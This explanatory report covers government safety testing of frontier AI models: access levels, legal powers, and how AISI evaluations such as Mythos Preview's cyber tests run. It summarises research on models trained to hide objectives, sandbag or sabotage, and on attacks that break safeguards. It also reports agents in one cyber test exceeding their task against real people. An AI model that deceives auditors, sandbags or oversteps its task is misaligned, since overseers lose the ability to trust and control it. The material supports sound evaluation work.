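# Government Access to Frontier AI Models for Safety Testing, and Whether the Law Should Require It

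## Background: the models, the evaluators and the question

Companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government access means that these companies let public bodies examine their models, usually shortly before release, to find out what harm the models could do. Britain set up the first state-backed institute for this work in 2023, and the United States followed. Both institutes depend on the developers' consent. The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and only legislation could give it that power.

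### What a model consists of

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, plus the software that produces those numbers and puts them to use.

The numbers in a model's file are called weights. A developer starts with random weights, feeds the network enormous quantities of text, code and images, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Everything the model can do depends on its weights, but nobody can tell what it can do just by reading them, so people find out mainly by running it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file, enough suitable chips and some fairly standard software can run the model.

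"Model code" is a looser term that covers several kinds of software. Training code defines the network's structure, prepares the data and adjusts the weights. It contains much of a developer's know-how, though a thief who took only the training code would still have to find the data and pay for the computing. Other code runs the finished model by loading the weights, converting a user's request into numbers and generating the reply piece by piece. Where the model works as an agent, additional code connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and keeps it running over many steps. This surrounding software can greatly affect what the same weights achieve, so two testers with different software may reach different conclusions about the same model.

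Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights and others are outside them. Refusal training changes the weights by training the model further on examples of harmful requests, which makes it likely to decline them. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen what a user sends and what the model returns. Someone who stole the weights would not get the filters, and could remove most of the refusals with a modest amount of further training. An evaluator who can use only the finished product may see a dangerous request fail without knowing whether the model lacked the ability or a filter blocked the request.

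Reports that a government has "access to the code" of an AI system are therefore ambiguous. The phrase could refer to the training software, the programs that run or filter the model, or (mistakenly, but fairly often) the weights. Often it refers to none of these. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an arrangement for "early access to AI models for safety testing", which can mean only that officials use the finished model before the public does, while the weights and code stay on the developer's computers.

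### Who the evaluators are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in 2025. The institute describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models.

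AISI can test whatever developers choose to provide, publish its findings and advise ministers. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company that withholds one or forbid a release.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't describe how capable the models are. Many documents still use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

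CAISI is small and unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress asked why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration was planning in October to have three senior CAISI officials answer to the White House. Some critics fear that political staff could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

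CAISI has no more power than AISI to compel a developer, but its parent department, Commerce, can put pressure on one. In June 2026 it effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A developer presumably considers this when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI.

The European AI Office is the main exception to the voluntary pattern. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and can require access and fine a company that refuses. The British design has spread elsewhere, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Most of these organisations do research and coordination and have no enforcement role. Several run their tests on Inspect, a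 software framework that AISI wrote and released freely.

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, whereas AI developers share details of their models voluntarily, as ABC News observed. The agency can also buy a car from a dealer and test it without anyone's permission, but an unreleased AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls. Evaluators therefore cannot test it unless the developer cooperates or a law requires access.

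### What an evaluation tries to establish

An evaluation is a set of experiments on a running model. Government evaluators focus on dangers to national security and public safety, and do not test most of what customers care about, such as writing quality.

Cyberattack is the danger that has developed fastest. Evaluators give a model flawed software or a simulated company network and record how far it gets. In April 2026, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter from two British ministers, warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work, such as finding weaknesses, that had once required rare expertise. The warning drew on a test by AISI, which had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the letter as quoted in Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*.

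To assess the risk of biological weapons, evaluators need to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine. They can ask the model expert-level questions, have it find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or compare volunteers who have its help with volunteers who do not. They stop well short of making a weapon, so their results are always indirect.

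Loss of human control is harder to test for, because the danger comes from the model's own conduct and not from a malicious user. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, addressed this risk in his 2025 *Letter AI Security Institute*, citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Testers look for models that evade monitoring, disobey instructions when they have a chance to, or behave better when their inputs suggest that they are being tested. By November 2026 AISI's leaders were much blunter, and the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", and no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute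 was especially concerned about developers using AI to build its successors. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly double its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

If AISI is right about this, an evaluation can show that a model did something dangerous under test, but it cannot certify a model as safe. A clean result is weaker evidence because a better tester, or the same tester with another month, might have found dangerous behavior.

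Evaluators also attack the safeguards by writing prompts designed to get past the refusals and filters. A capable model poses less risk to the public with strong safeguards than with weak ones, so a government needs to know about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

Governments want all this before release because acting afterwards may come too late. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw a model or tighten its filters, but attackers may have used it in the meantime. Early testing gives defenders some time. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and let a limited group, including AISI, try it first, and the ministers could warn businesses while most attackers still had no access to it. Officials feel short of time. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology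 officer, told The Star that she is kept awake by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

Public release is an imperfect deadline for testing, however, because developers use models inside their own companies first. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". A test done only in the last weeks before a public launch would come too late to prevent an accident inside the developer's own systems.

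### Pledges, contracts, statutes and treaties

Governments and companies call their arrangements "commitments", "agreements", "frameworks" and "accords", but these labels are a poor guide to how binding the arrangements are. A more useful question is who could do something about a breach.

If a company breaks a voluntary pledge, others can usually only complain in public. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check on them.

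A contract binds the parties who sign it, and either can sue over a breach. A developer and an evaluator might use one to set what the evaluator may see, how long it has and what it must keep secret. Outsiders generally cannot enforce the contract, and once it expires the developer can decline to sign another. Many agreements in this field are weaker than contracts. For example, AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind rests on a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions without creating duties a court would enforce.

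A statutory duty of access would require developers, whether or not they agree, to give a named public body specified access, and a regulator or a court could penalise refusal. The duty would be much harder to enforce against a company with no offices, staff or customers in the country.

Treaties bind states. In Britain, a treaty gives officials no new power over a company until Parliament passes an act to implement it. If a government fails to do its part, it is mostly up to other governments to respond, through whatever inspections, disputes procedure or retaliation the treaty allows. A declaration by heads of government at a summit is a pledge by states, not a treaty.

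Real arrangements blur these lines. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described developers' participation as voluntary. The finished framework tests models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Officials completed it in August but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not tell what the companies had agreed to. Also in June, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved. The order is voluntary in its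 legal form, but that description does not capture the pressure on a company that wants to launch a product.

A third party can also interrupt access that depends on a company's consent. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, during which it had no legal claim against anyone.

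### Three open questions

Access can mean a log-in to the finished product, a copy without its filters, or a view of the weights. These allow very different tests and expose the developer to very different risks.

Opinions differ on whether the law should make access compulsory. ARI and its fellow signatories told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. OpenAI said of the June restrictions that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), while members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

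Another question is whether countries could agree on it. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs AI was at a "tipping point" and has promised to push for major safeguards ahead of the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain can propose such terms, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that global guardrails need the United States and China on board.

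## What evaluators can be shown: outputs, weights, code and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access to AI models. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access, a term the paper coined, covers related material such as source code, training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

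How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they are testing for. To find out whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, the evaluator can ask the model to try and see whether the attack works. Objectives that the developer did not intend are much harder to detect. Training rewards whatever scores well, so if the scoring is flawed, a model can learn to get high scores at the expense of doing the task well. Such a model might look well behaved in every conversation an evaluator tries.

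### Black-box access

The most limited access is a log-in to the product that the public will get, which often doesn't let evaluators see why a request failed. A developer can fix much of this without revealing the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list several additions that they still count as black-box access. One is a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse and so attempts requests that the public version would decline. If evaluators can also switch off the filters, they can run the same prompts with and without them. Checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, show when an ability or a habit first appeared. The developer can also reveal the model's full chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, which sometimes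 shows that a poor score came from a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

An evaluator looking for an unintended objective can then ask the model about it directly, read the model's reasoning, and test it in situations where the suspected objective conflicts with the user's interests. This may reveal, for example, that the model tries to please its grader at the user's expense.

Finding no problems in a model's outputs does not prove that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite set of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on the vast number of remaining inputs. Evaluators tend to test for problems they have already imagined, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached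 their decisions.

### Grey-box access

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Evaluators with grey-box access may see these numbers, usually as log-probabilities. Developers can also let them change how the model picks tokens, read the scores safety filters assign, or see some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text.

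Probabilities are useful for rare events. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, while an attacker can keep trying. With the log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. (This works best for short answers. When a model reasons at length first, the probability depends on the reasoning, and the evaluator has to sample after all.)

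The right to fine-tune is probably more valuable. Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on examples the evaluator chooses, and it can bring out abilities that earlier training had only hidden. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this, so fine-tuning gives some idea of what someone who stole the weights could do. The evaluator does not need a copy of the weights, because developers can run the training on their own computers. OpenAI sold customers such a service for its older model GPT-3.5.

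Grey-box access gives the evaluator more ways to investigate whether the model has an unintended objective. The output probabilities may show that the model nearly produced an admission. The evaluator could also train the model to answer questions about itself candidly and then ask again, although it would be hard to know whether the training had revealed the answer or created it. Even then, the evaluator would see only part of the process that produced the behavior.

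### White-box access

Full access covers the weights, all the activations and the gradients. A gradient measures how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and evaluators can use them to search systematically for inputs that break the safeguards. These inputs often look like gibberish, and a person writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find them. Evaluators without the weights can get some of the same benefit by running the search on an open-weight model and trying the results on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method.

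An evaluator can also alter the activations directly, rather than through the input, to see whether a bad behavior can be triggered at all. Another approach is interpretability, which means working out what the activations represent. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one concept in them, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activations down into many features, which people or other models then try to label.

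Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an evaluator who worries that a model panders to users' politics can only collect conversations and check them. With white-box access, the evaluator can also test whether a classifier can identify the user as conservative or liberal from the model's activations. If it cannot, the model probably does not hold the information it would need to pander. Sampling outputs can hardly ever provide this kind of evidence that a behavior is absent.

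To detect the unintended objective, an evaluator would look for features that become active when the objective is relevant, even in innocent conversations. But interpretability is still an immature science, and a feature's label is only a guess at what the feature represents. Evaluators also can't tell from the weights where an objective came from.

A developer can give evaluators what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, which lets them run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but not copy the weights. Evaluators don't need to ask the developer for access to open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

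### Outside-the-box access, and how code compares with weights

The same training code can produce many models with different weights, depending on the data, the random starting weights and other choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) concludes that an auditor with only the training data, the training procedure or the network's design can check for obvious flaws but cannot establish how the finished model behaves. The auditor needs access to the trained model to do that, or at least the ability to give it inputs and see its outputs.

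Code is a better guide to the developer's aims. Around 2017, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recounts, a formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxic content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned it at the start, without first having to notice a pattern in what the feed promoted.

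The software around a finished model can also change after a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a developer can alter a product's risks considerably without changing the weights, by adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Access to code also saves labor. A developer may have spent months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an evaluator without them has to repeat that search.

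When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google seems to have been right about performance, since no one can tell from code what a trained model will do, but evaluators mostly want code for other purposes.

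Outside-the-box access also includes training data. A list of excluded topics gives evaluators a rough idea of what a model may have learned. Knowing how much of the data covers a topic such as virology gives them a better idea, and being able to search the data is better still. Developers can likewise share internal test results in forms ranging from a bare assertion to complete transcripts. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Transcripts would let an evaluator see whether the developer tested badly or reported only the favorable runs.

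Evaluators can also be shown records of the company's conduct, such as incident reports, logs of who approved a release, and accounts of how it used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see these and to interview staff, partly because a developer never has just one model. It also keeps research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship product could pass a thorough examination while the company runs a riskier system elsewhere.

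An evaluator looking for an unintended objective needs some of this material to learn what the developer intended, which studying the weights cannot reveal. The model specification is the developer's official description of how the model should behave. The training code shows what the developer actually rewarded, and the data may contain the examples that taught the model something else. None of this proves that the model has the unintended objective, so the evaluator still has to test the model.

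### The search for a hidden objective

Anthropic turned this problem into a contest in 2025, described by Marks and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a version of Claude to put high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, ahead of what people wanted. They invented 52 biases that such graders might have, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish, and taught the model about them. They then trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

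Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model over the internet, failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, told VentureBeat that in audits like these, teams of people spend "a few days" on a small number of cases.

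One successful technique was to have the model write the user's lines, which chat models can do because they are trained on dialogues. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. Marks said the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the objective was influencing the model, even during innocuous queries.

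The exercise shows that people can find a concealed objective if they have enough access, but it is much weaker evidence about which kinds of access they need. Only one team worked without the weights, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other three had both weights and data, so we cannot tell from the results how much each helped. The researchers also planted the objective on purpose. An objective that emerged by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data or be less well hidden.

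A rerun with AI investigators helps a little with the first two problems, because an AI system can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 percent. Interpretability and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, which suggests that the weights alone would not have been enough. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the investigators, so the success rates may overstate the investigators' ability.

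### Is good black-box access enough?

A developer could reply that hidden objectives are a special case, and that governments mostly want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network or help someone grow a pathogen. To test for that, an evaluator needs a model without refusals or filters, good software to run it in, and enough time and computing power. Giving the evaluator the weights as well would add risk but little information.

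*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and lists its practical merits. Evaluators can use the same tests on every developer's models, need not redesign them when the network's design changes, and examine the system that people will really use. The best-placed evaluators also now get much more than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues found insufficient in January 2024. Outside evaluators of closed models then got little more than queries and summary documents, and one of the paper's complaints was that they could not study a filter separately from the model behind it. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have since given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak.

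*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether seeing a model's internals helps evaluators. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to find the behaviors, with ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat. The three best tools raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. All three were black-box tools, in which a helper model wrote a wide variety of inputs and the investigator read the results. Tools that read or altered the activations helped somewhat on the easier models, but on models trained more strongly to conceal their behavior, they did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

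This is the best evidence for the developer's reply, and it should make people more cautious about assuming that deeper access means a better audit. Still, the tools that performed best can't be used through a chat window. One writes the opening words of the model's answer, another has the model continue raw text with no chat format, and the third has it write the user's lines. The benchmark also left out fine-tuning and searches of the training data, so it tested interpretability tools, not deeper access as a whole. Some of the white-box failures were also the investigator's fault. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A better investigator might have followed up on the clue. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind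 beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Behavioral testing does work when a model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a blind test in which a researcher, helped by an automated auditor, correctly identified the three sabotaging models among five within two hours. The three had not been trained to conceal the sabotage from auditors, and the automated auditor alone would have caught only one of them.

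Capability scores can understate what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing the model's refusals and filters does not solve this problem. The AI Security Institute warns that sandbagging "could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions". It ran a contest with partners in which one team built models that sandbagged and another tried to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that black-box methods failed against models trained to imitate a weaker one. Probes of the activations were more promising but raised false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing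 it. These models had been trained to sandbag in a fairly simple way, and a model that sandbagged without being trained to might be harder to fix.

An evaluator measuring a dangerous capability does not need to prove that the model is sandbagging, as long as the measurement is accurate. Good black-box access plus the right to fine-tune seems reasonable for this purpose, and it lets the developer keep the weights. Black-box access alone is adequate only if the evaluator already has reason to believe that the model is not sandbagging. The case for access to internals and training data is stronger for questions about a model's objectives, though it rests on a handful of contests with artificial models.

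### Two scales of access

Two papers from January 2026 propose standard levels for access and assurance. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on what a developer provides, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how far a skeptic can rely on an audit's conclusions. They have private auditors in mind, although they think the highest level would probably need government involvement.

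| Level | Access to the model | Other material | When it fits, or what it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, model specification, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, description of safeguards | Fits minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter scores | AL1 plus tool configurations and internal test methods | Fits significant jumps in capability |
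| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, freer fine-tuning, direct access to filters | AL2 plus contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | Fits step changes, releases that depend on the result, or cases where privacy tools make it safe |
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, logits, filters on or off | A few internal documents, written assurances, some interviews | Detects obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards |
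| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Logs, computing records, safety documents, part of the training data, wider interviews | Detects negligence and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Training data, full computing records, any process or relevant employee | Detects most concealment |
| AAL-4 | AAL-3 plus inspection of deployed configurations | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits by several independent teams | Detects deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

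The AL and AAL numbers do not correspond. AL3 gives an evaluator nearly everything about one model, but no information about the developer's other models or how it uses its computing power, so it could not meet the AAL-3 standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

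The familiar labels also vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues class chain of thought as black-box, while the glossary in Brundage and colleagues lists it as grey-box (although their AAL-1 includes it alongside "black-box API access"). Fine-tuning on one's own data is grey-box for Charnock and colleagues, but Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or its de facto equivalent. Training data is part of white-box access in one glossary and outside the box in another, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as part of white-box access. A contract or law that promised "white-box access" without defining it would invite a dispute over whether it included the data and the code, so it would be safer to list the items.

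The advice on when to use each access level also has a weakness. Charnock and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for AL2, which they suggest for models with a significant jump in capability. But someone, presumably the developer using its own tests, has to judge the size of the jump before the outside evaluators start. A model that sandbagged on those tests would look like a minor update and get AL1, which excludes fine-tuning, the one method that reliably restored full performance in the AISI contest. It would make more sense to include fine-tuning in the minimum access for any new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks.

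## How a government test runs, from notice to report

In Britain and the United States, a government test of an unreleased model begins when the developer decides to offer it. The developer chooses the version, the date and how much else to reveal. The evaluators choose their tests and draw their own conclusions, but they cannot stop the release.

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the British ministers' warning to businesses in April 2026, is a useful example because AISI published its results in some detail.

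### Notice, terms and set-up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave AISI early access to it, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI did not report in its write-up how many days of access it had.

Sometimes the evaluators get no access before launch. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly had not tested them because of the White House's request to hold them back. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

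Once a developer has offered a model, it and the evaluators agree on which versions the evaluators will get, for how long, and what they may publish. A standing agreement can cover much of this in advance. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They provide for tests before and after release and allow some of the work to be done in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other parts of government may join the evaluation.

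Evaluators normally use the model through accounts on the developer's computers, and they build the test environment themselves, such as a simulated company network for the model to attack. Mistakes in this setup can do real damage. During one cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of its tests. AISI could then resume most of the work.

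### The tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of cyber test that AISI gave the model. One kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the harder levels, AISI averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

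These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to chain many steps together. So AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

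The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computer systems that an attacker has to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and had already gained access to the network. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. But the scores may understate what an attacker with a large budget could achieve with the model, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit.

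The published evaluation covers what the model can do at its best. Testers check its safeguards separately. Software can run a known attack on the safeguards thousands of times, but people still do much of the work of inventing new attacks.

### Findings, repairs and publication

Evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. AISI's write-up on Mythos Preview mentions no change that Anthropic made in response. A dangerous ability is hard to remove, particularly when defenders want to use it to find flaws in their own software. In practice, the developer can restrict who can use the model, as Anthropic did, or strengthen its safeguards.

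Flaws in safeguards are easier to repair. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the 2025–26 annual accounts of AISI's parent department, credit the institute with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" through pre-deployment evaluations. We cannot tell from that total how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed. Charnock and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 as evidence that evaluation results can help companies improve their safeguards.

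To confirm a repair, evaluators need the repaired version and enough time to attack it again, and the developer decides whether to provide them. Evaluators should also try variations of the original prompt, because a developer can block one prompt while similar ones still work.

The public learns much more about some tests than others. AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview with advice to businesses on basic precautions, such as installing security updates and keeping logs. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some on unreleased models. The count is evidence that developers cooperate, but it is not evidence that the tests changed anything.

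### Where the process breaks

Evaluators often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Other evaluations have run for more than 20 working days. An evaluator can run its existing tests in a few days. With a few weeks, it can also design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in them and repeat surprising results, which reduces false alarms and missed dangers.

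A longer window does not help much if the evaluator has run out of hard tests. In June 2026, METR briefly tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Doing so from testing alone would have required more hard tasks, which take time to build. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. With access to an early checkpoint months before launch, evaluators would learn sooner that they need harder tasks. They could then spend about 20 working days testing the near-final version, roughly the most that the 30-day American review window allows.

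A model can also change after the test. In May 2026, a month after the original launch, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck, since no model had completed it before. Anyone relying on the April results in May would have underestimated the model.

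AISI has also had trouble keeping up with the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI could discover the change in Mythos because it received the new checkpoint. The general remedy is to test the version the developer will release, keep the evaluators' access open afterwards, and have the developer tell them about any substantial change.

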